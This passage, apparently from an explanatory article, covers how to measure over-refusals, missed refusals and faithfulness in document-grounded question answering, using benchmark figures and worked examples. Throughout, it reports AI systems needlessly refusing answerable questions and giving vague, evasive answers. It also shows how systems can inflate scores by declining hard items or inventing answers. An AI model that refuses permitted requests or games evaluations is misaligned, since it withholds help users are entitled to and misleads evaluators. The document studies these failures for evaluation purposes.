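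Muller and colleagues treat some hedges more leniently than *MARO* does. They consider it normal to add related information after a correct refusal, because it keeps users from getting frustrated, and they give it full marks if it is useful. The same response to an answerable question is a wrong refusal, however helpful the added information is. The Cheongju response might pass or fail under this approach, depending on whether a reader would take the older subsidies as background or as the answer.

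In this method, the judge scores relevance only if the response attempts an answer, and completeness only if the documents contain one. A response with a completeness score but no relevance score is therefore a wrong refusal, because it declined a question the documents could answer. If both scores are missing, the refusal was correct.

GPT-4 gave the expected result on 98.6% of the tests for recognising wrong refusals, slightly above the human annotators' 96.5%. GPT-4o scored 83.3% and Llama-3-70B 85.4%. These are old models, and a current judge may do better, but any judge could rank ordinary answers sensibly and still mishandle extreme cases such as refusals. Developers often validate a cheap judge by checking that its scores correlate with those of a stronger one, which can miss this problem. Prometheus 2 8x7B, a model trained for grading, correlated better with GPT-4 on completeness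 than Mixtral 8x7B, the general model it was built from (0.62 against 0.43), but it passed only 25% of the completeness tests, against Mixtral's 61%.

The tests are deliberately difficult and draw mainly on Wikipedia, so a judge's pass rate does not show how often it errs on a developer's own traffic. People have to label a sample of real responses to estimate that error rate.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

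An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can correct the over-refusal rate for them. System B refused 40 of its 700 answerable questions, so its true rate is 5.7%. Suppose the judge correctly flags 90% of refusals and wrongly flags 2% of answers. It then flags 36 of the 40 refusals and about 13 of the 660 answers, which gives a measured rate of 49 out of 700, or 7.0%. More than a quarter of the flagged responses are actually answers.

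*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the relationship behind this. In the terms used here:

reported rate = catch rate × true rate + false-flag rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true rate = (reported rate − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

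For System B this is (0.070 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.057, the rate we started from.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. With these error rates, the judge overstates true rates below 16.7% and understates those above it. System A's true over-refusal rate is 72%, but the same judge would give a raw figure of 65.4%. The judge therefore makes A and B look more alike than they are.

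In practice the error rates are also estimates. Suppose people had labelled 100 refusals and 100 answers and found exactly the rates above. The 95% confidence interval that Lee and colleagues recommend for System B's true rate would then run from 0.6% to 9.1%. Most of that width comes from uncertainty about the 2% false-flag rate, because nearly all of B's responses are answers and a small change in that rate affects hundreds of them. Labelling 180 answers and 20 refusals instead would narrow the interval by about a sixth. None of this corrects errors in the answerability labels, which the formula assumes are right.

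A judge's error rates can differ between systems, so rates measured on one system may not be valid for another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a test on biology questions in which judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for another. Correcting for judge error with the same rates for both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was more accurate.

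The same could easily happen with refusals, because some systems decline in a stock phrase and others in a paragraph. Suppose another invented system refuses 8% of answerable questions, but words its refusals so variously that the judge catches only 60% of them. The judge would report a refusal rate of 6.6%, and correcting that figure with System B's error rates would lower it to 5.3%. The system would then appear to refuse less often than B, although it actually refuses more often. Fiedler recommends checking a labelled sample from each system before sharing error rates between them, which uses up some of the labelling that sharing was meant to save.

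## Which refusal figures belong beside a faithfulness score?

The overall refusal rate is the easiest figure to produce because it needs no answerability labels, but it isn't very informative. System A refuses 80% of its questions, System B refuses 28%, and the ideal system, which refuses only the unanswerable questions, refuses 30%. System B looks almost ideal by this measure, although it refuses 40 questions that the documents answer and answers 60 that they don't. A system that refused 300 answerable questions and invented answers to all 300 unanswerable ones would also refuse 30%.

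The rate also depends on what people happen to ask:

overall refusal rate = over-refusal rate × answerable share + (1 − missed-refusal rate) × unanswerable share

System B refuses 5.7% of answerable questions and 80% of unanswerable ones, so if 30% of questions are unanswerable, its overall refusal rate is 0.057 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.28, or 28%. With the same system, the overall rate would be 13% if a tenth of the questions were unanswerable and 43% if half were. If a company's assistant starts refusing more often, employees may be asking about a new benefit that nobody has added to the handbook. The overall rate is still worth watching on live traffic, where nobody has labelled the questions, because a sudden change is a good reason to read a sample of refusals.

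### A minimum report

The table gives the figures a reader needs to interpret a faithfulness score. Each is listed with its count, denominator and 95% confidence interval, which indicates how far chance in the choice of questions could plausibly have moved the figure.

| Figure | Denominator | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness of answers given | Answers given | 190/200 = 95.0% (91.0–97.3%) | 610/720 = 84.7% (81.9–87.2%) |
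| Over-refusal rate | Answerable questions | 504/700 = 72.0% (68.6–75.2%) | 40/700 = 5.7% (4.2–7.7%) |
| Missed-refusal rate | Unanswerable questions | 4/300 = 1.3% (0.5–3.4%) | 60/300 = 20.0% (15.9–24.9%) |
| Supported-answer rate | Answerable questions | 190/700 = 27.1% (24.0–30.6%) | 610/700 = 87.1% (84.5–89.4%) |

System A is more faithful and answers fewer questions it should refuse, but it leaves nearly three quarters of the answerable questions without a supported answer. Readers can't infer the first two results from the third, or the third from the first two.

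The supported-answer rate is included to detect invented answers. If System B invented answers to the 40 questions it needlessly refused, its over-refusal rate would fall to zero, but its supported-answer rate would stay at 87.1% and its faithfulness would drop to 80.3%.

Counts are more useful than percentages alone because a reader can use them to work out the answer rate, or to estimate how the system would do with a different mix of questions. The report should also state whether "answerable" refers to the corpus or the retrieved passages, and how the evaluator classified hedged answers. If there are many hedged answers, a separate figure for them is sensible. One of Google's factuality benchmarks includes a "hedging rate". Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* recommends that journalists look at this rate, since a model that hedges more may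 be more useful to them than one that always answers.

Some responses are neither answers nor refusals. A request can time out, or a model can repeat itself until it reaches its length limit. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) tracked such repetition separately. With 128,000 tokens (word fragments) of documents in the prompt, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B hit the limit in 14% of its responses when the temperature, a setting for how random the output is, was 0, and in 2% when it was 1. These failures need their own row, because counting them as refusals would mistake a technical fault for caution, and dropping them would hide the fault.

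### Refusal precision and recall

Two further figures describe the refusals themselves. In the letters of the outcome table, where *C* is correct refusals, *R* is over-refusals and *M* is missed refusals:

refusal precision = *C* / (*C* + *R*)

refusal recall = *C* / (*C* + *M*)

System A has a precision of 37.0% (296/800) and a recall of 98.7% (296/300). System B has a precision of 85.7% (240/280) and a recall of 80.0% (240/300).

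Recall is one minus the missed-refusal rate, so reporting both is unnecessary. Precision adds information because it measures how far a user can trust a refusal. When System A replies that it can't find a rule in the handbook, the rule is there 63% of the time, so its precision is 37%. Refusing at random would give a precision of 30%, the share of unanswerable questions, so System A's refusals carry very little information about whether the documents contain the answer. When System B refuses, the documents contain the answer only 14% of the time.

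Precision changes with the mix of questions, as the overall refusal rate does. If *u* is the unanswerable share:

refusal precision = recall × *u* / (recall × *u* + over-refusal rate × (1 − *u*))

For System B, the formula gives a precision of 93% when half the questions are unanswerable but only 61% when a tenth are. Test sets often have a far larger share of unanswerable questions than real use does, which makes precision higher on the test than it would be in practice. A developer who can roughly estimate the real share can put it into the formula. The over-refusal and missed-refusal rates don't need this adjustment if the questions of each kind are about as hard in the test as in real use.

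### Comparing faithfulness on the same questions

Rescoring both systems on only the questions they both answered shows how much of System A's ten-point lead in faithfulness comes from attempting easier questions.

Suppose that both systems answered the same 195 questions. On those, System A gave 187 supported answers (95.9%) and System B gave 189 (96.9%). System A no longer leads, so its lead must have come from the questions that System B attempted and System A declined. The remaining one-point gap could easily be luck, because the systems differ on only ten of the shared questions: six where only System B's answer was supported and four where only System A's was.

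System B's 96.9% overstates how faithful it is in general, because a more cautious system has in effect picked the questions.

Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting hallucinations, has used this method on a large scale. In the August 2025 version of its *Hallucination Leaderboard*, models summarised 1,000 short documents and a detection model checked each summary against its source. Vectara calculated each model's hallucination rate from only the 831 documents that every model had summarised. No model could lower its rate by skipping a hard document, because Vectara then excluded that document for every model.

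Scoring faithfulness only on documents that every system answered tends to leave fewer documents as more systems join, because one system's refusal removes a document for all of them. A system that always refused would leave nothing to compare. An evaluator can avoid this by comparing systems two at a time or by requiring a minimum answer rate for entry.

### How far chance can move the figures

If an assistant refuses none of 50 answerable questions, its observed over-refusal rate is zero, but the result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of almost 6%, or about one needless refusal in every 17 answerable questions. This is because the chance of seeing no refusals in *n* independent questions is (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the true rate, and that chance is 5% when *p* is 5.8% and *n* is 50.

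The upper limit is approximately 3/*n*, which gives 6% for 50 questions and 1% for 300. This approximation is too high for very small samples, but the exact formula works for them. In the Korean policy study, the plain RAG system correctly refused all ten unanswerable questions in the first run, but its true missed-refusal rate could still have been as high as 26%.

When the observed rate isn't close to 0 or 100%, the usual 95% interval is:

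*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Halving the interval's width takes four times as many questions. This formula wrongly gives an interval of zero width when there are no refusals, so the intervals in the table above use Wilson's method, which works better for rates near 0% or 100%. For each rate, *n* is that rate's denominator, so a test with 950 answerable questions and 50 unanswerable ones has an *n* of 950 for over-refusal but only 50 for missed refusals.

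Public rankings often depend on differences that are too small to trust. The best model in Vectara's August 2025 table hallucinated in 0.6% of summaries, and the two models tied for sixth did so in 1.1%. With 831 documents, those rates correspond to five and nine summaries. A difference of four summaries is not statistically significant, even though the models summarised the same texts.

Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces only the error that arises because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. Roig ran one model, Qwen3 235B, on two servers with the same type of hardware and the temperature set to zero. It invented answers to 24.0% of the unanswerable questions on one server and 21.6% on the other. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026), which compares companies that host the same AI models, increased the repeats on its long-document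 test from 10 to 25 per question. The average 95% interval narrowed from ±4.7 points to ±2.6, though a change of grading model may account for some of that.

Repeats suit that purpose because the comparison is between hosts on a fixed set of questions. They don't show how a system would do on new questions. Fifty questions asked ten times each are still a sample of fifty, and an interval calculated as if there were 500 would be much too narrow. Ten rewordings of one question, or twenty questions about one page of the handbook, cause a milder version of the same problem. None of these intervals accounts for the judge model's mistakes, which have to be corrected separately.

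### Breakdowns by topic, language and question type

An overall refusal rate can hide a group of users the system serves badly. Suppose 600 of System B's answerable questions are in English and 100 are in Polish, and it refuses 12 of the English questions and 28 of the Polish ones. The overall rate is still 40/700, or 5.7%, but the rate is 2% for English questions and 28% for Polish ones. The confidence intervals, about 1–3% and 20–37%, are far apart, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

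There is good evidence that the length and type of material matter. When Roig tested GLM-4.6, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, it invented answers to 7% of unanswerable questions with 32,000 tokens of documents, 14% with 128,000 and 72% with 200,000. Testing it only on small document sets would not have revealed this increase. Another model, Qwen3 14B, correctly answered 83% of questions that needed one document but only 44% of those that required combining several.

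The evidence on topic concerns hallucination more than refusal. Vectara divided over 7,700 articles in a newer version of its leaderboard into categories such as law, medicine and sport, and found consistent differences in hallucination rates between them. Rates were also higher for complex articles than for simple ones, and tended to rise with length. Refusals probably vary in the same way, but Vectara's breakdowns don't cover them. The evidence on language is weaker still. Roig used only English documents and questions, and cautions that other languages may give different results. A developer with users in several languages will have to measure each one directly.

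Small groups have wide intervals, and when a report has many groups, a few will look bad by chance. If it covers 20 topics, one of the 20 95% intervals can be expected to miss its true rate. An unusually high rate in one topic is a reason to test more questions on that topic before trying to fix anything.

### What existing leaderboards report

Three public evaluations each publish part of the minimum report: Vectara's, Roig's, and Lech Mazur's *confabulations* (2025), a GitHub benchmark of how often models invent answers to questions about documents.

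| Evaluation | Faithfulness of answers given | Over-refusal | Missed refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara | Yes | Approximately, through the answer rate | No |
| Mazur | No | Yes | Yes |
| Roig | No | Only combined with wrong answers | Yes |

Vectara asks models to summarise articles and calculates the hallucination rate from completed summaries only. It publishes the answer rate alongside the hallucination rate because a model could lower the latter by declining difficult articles. When Vectara launched its newer leaderboard in late 2025, it limited its chart of the 25 best models to those with answer rates of at least 95%.

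This threshold limits the effect of refusals but doesn't remove it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite led the chart with a hallucination rate of 3.3%. If a model with that rate answered exactly 95% of the time, its rate over all the articles could range from 3.1%, had it summarised every refused article faithfully, to 8.1%, had it hallucinated in every one. Refusals could therefore account for the whole of a one- or two-point difference between models near the threshold. They would be much less able to explain the ten-point gap between Flash-Lite and Gemini 3 Pro, which had a rate of 13.6%.

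The older leaderboard had no such threshold for its main table. In August 2025, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 tied with one other model for sixth place, with an answer rate of only 89.5%. The 95% rule would have excluded it and four others. The low answer rate casts less doubt on its rank than it otherwise would, because Vectara compared models on the 831 shared documents.

It is less clear what kind of refusal the answer rate measures. According to Vectara, refusals on the older leaderboard were safety refusals, caused by content restrictions, and particular words in harmless texts could trigger the filters. The newer leaderboard's prompt instead instructs models to reply "I am unable to summarize this text" when a passage's content is missing or insufficient. Since the dataset consists of real articles, almost all of these replies are presumably over-refusals. The leaderboard has no set of passages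 that a model should decline, so it doesn't measure missed refusals.

Refusal rates also depend on how refusals are counted. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that the older leaderboard treated any response of five words or fewer as a refusal. The refusal sentence in the new prompt has seven words, so the old rule would miss it. They also note that Vectara left out articles with explicit content because models might refuse them, which will have raised answer rates.

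Mazur's leaderboard measures missed refusals and over-refusals on separate sets of questions. The first set has 201 questions that a person has confirmed the documents don't answer. The second has 2,612 questions that the documents do answer. The missed-refusal rate, which Mazur calls the "confabulation rate", is the share of the first set that a model answers. The over-refusal rate, which he calls the "non-response rate", is the share of the second set that a model declines to answer.

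The last update, in August 2025, includes models that now look old, but their results differ widely. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, with extended reasoning, confabulated on 2.5% of the unanswerable questions and declined 31.7% of the answerable ones. OpenAI's o3 confabulated on 24.8% and declined 4.0%. GPT-5, at 10.9% and 9.8%, came first in the ranking, which averages the two rates. Claude Opus 4.1 would have tied for first if the ranking had used confabulation alone.

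These rates are higher than ordinary users would see, because Mazur made the questions difficult on purpose and kept an unanswerable question only if at least one model had confabulated on it. Claude's 2.5% is five questions out of 201, with an interval of about 1–6%, so it is less precise than its 31.7%, which is accurate to within two points. The leaderboard doesn't check whether answers to the answerable questions are right, so a model that answered all of them wrongly would have a perfect non-response rate.

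Roig's method, RIKER, makes it possible to prove that an answer is absent. It uses templates to turn a database of invented facts into documents, so the evaluator knows exactly what the documents contain. Some questions are about people or things that appear in none of the documents, or about details that a particular document lacks. "Fabrication" is the error rate on these questions, and "grounding" is accuracy on questions whose answer is in a single document.

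Grounding scores and fabrication rates can vary independently. At their best settings with 32,000 tokens of documents, Llama 3.1 70B and GLM-4.5 Air had nearly the same grounding scores (90.2% and 91.5%) but very different fabrication rates (49.5% and 3.4%). A test with only answerable questions would have shown almost no difference between them.

Roig's "faithfulness" is accuracy over both sets of questions together, with needless refusals counted as errors and correct refusals as successes. This is quite different from the Ragas measure of the same name. For the invented systems, Roig's definition would give System A 48.6% instead of 95% and leave System B almost unchanged at 85.0%.

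The score is clearly better at detecting a system like A, but it depends on the mix of questions. Roig's published figures imply that the two sets were the same size, so a system that refused everything would score 50% and beat three of the 35 models tested. The grounding score doesn't distinguish a refusal from a wrong answer when a model fails on an answerable question, so GLM-4.5 Air's 8.5% of failures could be mostly refusals or mostly wrong answers. Roig's data release includes the models' raw outputs, so another researcher could count the refusals.

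## Can one score combine grounding, answering and refusing?

Separate rates describe a system well but don't rank it, so anyone who wants a leaderboard has to decide how much each rate counts. They could average several measures, or fail any response that avoids the question. Both methods put System B ahead of System A, by a margin that depends on the test. The Refusal Index, a newer measure, measures only whether a system refuses the right questions, regardless of how often it refuses.

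### Trust-Score

Song and colleagues, who reported the model that answered 14 of 948 questions, proposed Trust-Score as a remedy. It is a plain average of three parts:

Trust-Score = (grounded refusals + answer correctness + citation quality) / 3

That model did very badly on answer correctness and very well on citation quality. The grounded-refusal part measures whether a system answers and refuses the right questions. It uses F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, once for refusals and once for answers. In the letters of the outcome table:

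F1 for refusals = 2*C* / (2*C* + *R* + *M*)

F1 for answers = 2(*S* + *U*) / (2(*S* + *U*) + *R* + *M*)

The grounded-refusal score is the mean of the scores for refusals and answers. System A scores 592/1,100 = 0.54 for refusals and 392/900 = 0.44 for answers, so its mean is 0.49. System B scores 0.83 for refusals and 0.93 for answers, so its mean is 0.88.

Over-refusals (*R*) and missed refusals (*M*) appear in both denominators, so each kind of mistake lowers both F1 scores. Unsupported answers to answerable questions (*U*) don't lower either one. If System B invented answers to the 40 questions it needlessly refused, its grounded-refusal score would rise from 0.88 to 0.92, so the correctness and citation parts have to penalize those answers.

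If every supported answer in the example is complete and citation quality equals faithfulness, System A's Trust-Score is 0.62 and System B's is 0.86. This 24-point gap is smaller than the 39-point gap on grounded refusals alone because the citation part still averages over answers only, which gives System A a citation score of 0.95.

That leaves a loophole for systems that refuse almost every question. ELI5, the set of questions that ask for long explanations, has 207 answerable questions and 793 unanswerable ones. A system that gave one complete, perfectly cited answer and refused the other 999 questions would score 44.7 for grounded refusals, 1.0 for correctness and 100 for citations. Its Trust-Score would be 48.6, higher than the 46.3 scored by the best of the small open models in the paper's main ELI5 results. Taking the harmonic mean of the three parts would close the loophole, lowering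 this system's score to 2.8, because a harmonic mean stays close to its lowest component.

### What a system earns by always refusing

A system that refuses all 1,000 ELI5 questions has a refusal precision of 79.3% and a recall of 100%, so its F1 for refusals is 2 × 793 / (1,000 + 793), or 0.885. Its F1 for answers is zero, so the mean of the two is 44.2 out of 100. A system that always answers gets 17.2. On ASQA, where most questions are answerable, always answering scores higher than always refusing.

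| Question set | Answerable | Unanswerable | Always refuse | Always answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 610 | 338 | 26.3 | 39.2 |
| QAMPARI | 295 | 705 | 41.4 | 22.8 |
| ELI5 | 207 | 793 | 44.2 | 17.2 |

If *u* is the unanswerable share of the questions, always refusing scores *u* / (1 + *u*) and always answering scores (1 − *u*) / (2 − *u*), so neither policy can reach 50%.

A system that refuses at random, as often as questions are unanswerable, does better than both and scores about 50 on any mix. This is a more useful baseline than zero. System A's refusals are somewhat better than random, but it refuses so many more questions than it should that it scores 49, just below the baseline.

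The mix of answerable and unanswerable questions also changes the gap between systems' scores, even when their behaviour stays the same. If Systems A and B kept their over-refusal and missed-refusal rates but faced the ELI5 mix, A's grounded-refusal score would rise from 0.49 to 0.66 and B's would fall from 0.88 to 0.79. If 95% of questions were unanswerable, A would lead by 0.67 to 0.61. A developer whose users mostly ask answerable questions should therefore give little weight to a ranking from ELI5.

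### What happened when models trained towards the score

Song and colleagues also developed a training method, Trust-Align, that targets the faults Trust-Score penalises. It uses 19,000 examples, each with a question, some documents, a preferred response and a worse one. For an unanswerable question, the preferred response is a refusal and the worse one is an answer. The worse responses came from a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, which produced about 41,000 flawed responses, including 13,067 that answered an unanswerable question and 8,786 that refused an answerable one. Trust-Align then uses direct preference optimisation, which trains the model to make each preferred response more likely relative to the worse one.

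Across nine small models and three question sets, Trust-Align beat the other methods on Trust-Score in 26 of 27 cases. The table compares Llama-3-8B trained with FRONT, the citation method that almost never refuses, to the same model trained with Trust-Align. The two error rates follow from the published answer rates and grounded-refusal scores.

| FRONT → Trust-Align | ASQA | QAMPARI | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
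| Answer rate | 99% → 56% | 100% → 22% | 99.5% → 15.5% |
| Over-refusal rate | 0.2% → 32% | 0% → 50% | 0% → 65% |
| Missed-refusal rate | 98% → 35% | 100% → 11% | 99% → 10% |
| Answer correctness | 62.3 → 53.9 | 13.5 → 35.4 | 19.0 → 20.8 |
| Citation quality | 66.1 → 88.3 | 20.4 → 58.8 | 44.7 → 50.2 |
| Trust-Score | 56.7 → 69.2 | 18.9 → 55.0 | 27.2 → 44.9 |

The average can hide an increase in needless refusals. In the ELI5 column, Trust-Score rose by almost 18 points while the model went from refusing none of the answerable questions to refusing 134 of 207. Grounded refusals account for about 15 of those points, because the model also stopped answering some 700 unanswerable questions. Developers would disagree about whether to accept that trade-off. How much each kind of refusal affects Trust-Score depends on the mix of answerable and unanswerable questions, and nobody chose that mix to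 reflect how much a needless refusal harms a user.

Trust-Align made some models answer more questions and others fewer. On ASQA, Llama-3-8B answered 1.5% of questions with only a prompt and 56% after training, while Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 92% to 59%. Correctness improved for all nine models on QAMPARI, but for only five on ELI5 and two on ASQA. Song and colleagues attribute the drops in correctness mainly to the trained models refusing answerable questions.

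Trust-Align lost in only one case, on ELI5 with Qwen-2.5-7B. The FRONT version of the model scored 46.3 and answered 58% of the questions, while the Trust-Align version scored 45.0 and answered 21%. Their scores were about one point apart even though they differed greatly in how often they answered.

### Failing answers that avoid the question

The most obvious way for a system to avoid unsupported claims is to refuse, but it can also answer so vaguely that nothing it writes could be wrong. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google benchmark designed to catch such vague answers. Each of its 1,719 prompts has a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request that calls for a long response, and an instruction to use only the document.

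In one example, the document is a company's annual report and the user asks for the main reasons revenue fell in the third quarter. The response is "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The report supports that sentence, but the sentence gives no reasons. Judge models therefore check both whether the prompt supports every claim in a response and whether the response addresses the request. A response that doesn't address the request is "ineligible" and counts as inaccurate, however well grounded it is.

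The prompt writers made sure each document could satisfy its request, so refusing is never right. With perfect judges, the final score would be close to the supported-answer rate. The score needs no reference answers, so it takes less work to produce for long responses.

Disqualification changed the 2024 results only slightly.

| Model | Before disqualification | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental | 85.6 | 83.6 |
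| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 85.8 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.7 | 80.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.2 | 79.4 |
| GPT-4o | 79.8 | 78.8 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 62.1 | 61.7 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash replaced Gemini 1.5 Flash in first place, but the margins of error are almost two points either way, so neither model's lead is strong evidence that it is better.

The small drops don't prove that evasion was rare. A response was disqualified only if all three judges agreed it was ineligible. Jacovi and colleagues chose this rule to remove only the worst responses and keep the benchmark focused on grounding. The judges also seem to have missed most ineligible responses. In a test of 450 responses, GPT-4o missed 81% of the ineligible ones, Gemini 1.5 Pro missed 74% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 63%, on the reading of the published error rates that best fits how few responses the rule removed. Since all three had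 to agree, they could have caught at most 19% together. GPT-4o also flagged 5% of acceptable responses, so some of the disqualified ones may have been fine.

### FACTS Grounding since December 2025

Google released a second version in December 2025 as part of a wider set of factuality tests. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that Kaggle, Google's data-science competition platform, would hold the private questions and run the models. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) kept the same prompts and disqualification rule, but replaced the three judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 and revised the instructions for judging grounding.

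Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest grounding score in the new paper, 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%). OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2%. According to a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko, GPT-5.2 led Kaggle's board with 76.17% by March 2026. These figures are lower than the 2024 ones largely because the new judges find more ungrounded responses, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

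Part of the distance from 100% on the leaderboard is judge error, so a score of 76% doesn't mean that a quarter of responses contained inventions. On 320 responses that people had labelled, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, acting as judges, accepted only 83% and 73% of the grounded ones. If those rates held on the leaderboard, a flawless model would score about 78%. They can't hold exactly, because the same test implies that a model with no grounded responses would score about 42%, and o3 scored less than that. The leaderboard may still order models sensibly.

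A single pass mark also combines two kinds of failure, evasion and invention. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro both failed about 31% of the time, but one could have failed mostly by evading and the other mostly by inventing. The first version published scores before and after disqualification, whereas Cheng and colleagues give only the final grounding score.

Their results for another test in the set, FACTS Search, show how much this can matter. Models use a search engine to answer factual questions, and the results list separately how often each model declined to attempt one. Accuracy alone would not distinguish Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet from OpenAI's o4 mini, which were right 66.3% and 66.2% of the time. But Claude declined 22.6% of the questions and got about 11% wrong, while o4 mini declined 7.2% and got about 27% wrong.

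### Giving credit for correct refusals

FACTS Grounding excludes unanswerable requests. Its rule would count every correct refusal as a failure on a test that included such requests. Researchers at IBM fixed this by making the rule depend on whether the question has an answer.

Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues (2025), in *MTRAG*, built a benchmark of 110 conversations between people and a RAG system, which yield 842 test questions on Wikipedia articles, financial advice, government pages and technical documentation. A judge model first decides whether a response amounts to "I don't know", which it gets right more than 97% of the time. The score then follows from this table:

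| | Gives a full or partial answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| **Question fully or partly answerable** | Quality score, 0 to 1 | 0 |
| **Question unanswerable** | 0 | 1 |

The quality score can be Ragas faithfulness, a judge's comparison with a reference answer, or a measure of overlap with the reference answer and the passages. If a supported answer scores 1 and an unsupported one scores 0, the result equals Roig's version of faithfulness, which is 48.6% for System A and 85.0% for System B.

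This score is easier to interpret than an average of F1 scores. It is the supported-answer rate weighted by the answerable share, plus the correct-refusal rate weighted by the unanswerable share, so a developer can recalculate it for a different mix of questions. A system that always refuses scores exactly the unanswerable share. In the full benchmark that share is only 6.6% (55 of the 832 scored questions), so a system that never refuses would lose at most 6.6 points for it.

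Because so few questions are unanswerable, missed refusals are hard to see in the totals. Katsis and colleagues also report how often models correctly chose between answering and refusing on 426 questions with at most two relevant passages. If all 55 unanswerable questions are among them, as that selection rule suggests, a model that answered everything would have been right about 87% of the time. GPT-4o did best of the nine models tested with the relevant passages supplied, at 89%. Two Llama models scored much lower, with 78% for the 70-billion-parameter version and 71% for the 8-billion one. They did better than most on unanswerable questions, but only because they replied "I don't know" too often, and the zeros for needless refusals lowered their overall scores.

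Under the table's scoring, a correct refusal earns the full 1, but a good answer rarely does. GPT-4o's responses to answerable questions averaged 0.80 with the reference-comparing judge and 0.46 on the overlap measure. If *p* is the chance that a question is unanswerable and *q* is the average score for answering an answerable one, refusing earns *p* on average and answering earns *q*(1 − *p*). Refusing therefore has the higher expected score whenever *p* exceeds *q* / (1 + *q*). That threshold is 44% when *q* is 0.80 and only 32% when it is 0.46. Developers who tune a system to the overlap measure would push it to refuse questions that it could probably answer. Scoring rules that subtract points for wrong answers at least make such a threshold explicit.

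In the benchmark's full-pipeline setting, the labels depend on what the corpus contains, so a refusal after a failed search also earns 0.

*MTRAG-UN* (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026), a successor with a harder mix of questions, raised the share of unanswerable and partly answerable ones from 15% to 28% and tested newer models with the same scoring table. Most did worse on unanswerable questions than on others, but DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models did fairly well on them by often replying that they didn't know. The larger gpt-oss model also had the best scores overall, so its refusals did not lower its scores on other questions much.

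Rosenthal and colleagues also added questions too vague to answer, such as one about an unspecified fast-food chain. The right response is to ask which chain or list the options. Neither column of the table fits that response, so they score these questions with a separate judge. Models consistently did badly on them, usually because they guessed what the user meant.

The benchmark became a competition at SemEval-2026, part of an annual series of language-processing contests. The organisers did not reveal which questions were answerable, according to IBM's *MTRAGEval* page. They ranked complete RAG systems by a harmonic mean of quality and faithfulness measures, according to one team's account, *Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026). Another team ranked lower for generation (23rd of 26 and 20th of 29) than for retrieval. *uva-irlab-conv at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) attributes this mainly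 to the team's lack of an explicit method for unanswerable questions.

### The Refusal Index

An instruction to be cautious can change a system's result on any of these scores, even if the model is no better at recognising what it doesn't know. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure that ability separately in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference.

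The Refusal Index is the rank correlation, across questions, between the probability that the model refuses a question and the probability that it gets the question wrong if it has to answer. An index of 1 means the model is always more likely to refuse a harder question than an easier one. An index of 0 means its refusals are unrelated to its errors.

Nobody can observe those probabilities directly from one response per question, so Pan and colleagues run the test twice. In the first pass the model may refuse. In the second pass they repeat only the refused questions, with a prompt that forbids refusing. They then know, for every question, whether the model refused it and whether it was wrong when it did answer. They assume that each question has two hidden scores, one for the model's reluctance and one for the question's difficulty, and that both follow a bell curve. The model refuses when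 reluctance passes one threshold and errs when difficulty passes another. They find the correlation ρ between the hidden scores that best explains the four counts, and convert it:

Refusal Index = (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2)

Suppose a model refuses 500 of 1,000 questions and would get 500 wrong if it had to answer all 1,000. Random refusals would include about 250 of those errors. If the model's refusals include 350 of them, ρ is 0.59 and the index is 0.57.

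The next table shows what the same model would do with the same index if a prompt made it more or less likely to answer.

| Questions refused | Refused questions it would have got wrong | Correct answers given | Accuracy of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 166 | 466 | 58% |
| 500 | 350 | 350 | 70% |
| 800 | 466 | 166 | 83% |

Accuracy on attempted questions rises by 25 points from the first row to the last, for the same reason that a cautious system's faithfulness rises. The number of correct answers falls by almost two thirds, while the Refusal Index is 0.57 in every row.

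Real models came fairly close to this pattern. Pan and colleagues gave five models four prompts that encouraged different amounts of refusing on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The index's standard deviation across prompts averaged 9% of its mean, compared with 19% for accuracy on attempted questions. Google's Gemma-3-12B was an exception at 23%, but that result is doubtful because the model's published index on SimpleQA lies outside its own confidence interval. The index also agreed well with a far more compute-intensive method that asks each question 100 times and counts the refusals.

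The evidence that the index ranks models consistently is weaker. On a scale where 1 means that eight test settings all produced the same ranking, the index scored 0.47 and plain accuracy scored 0.87. The index scored highest only after Pan and colleagues statistically removed the effects of accuracy and refusal rate, with 0.49 compared with 0.39 for the next best measures.

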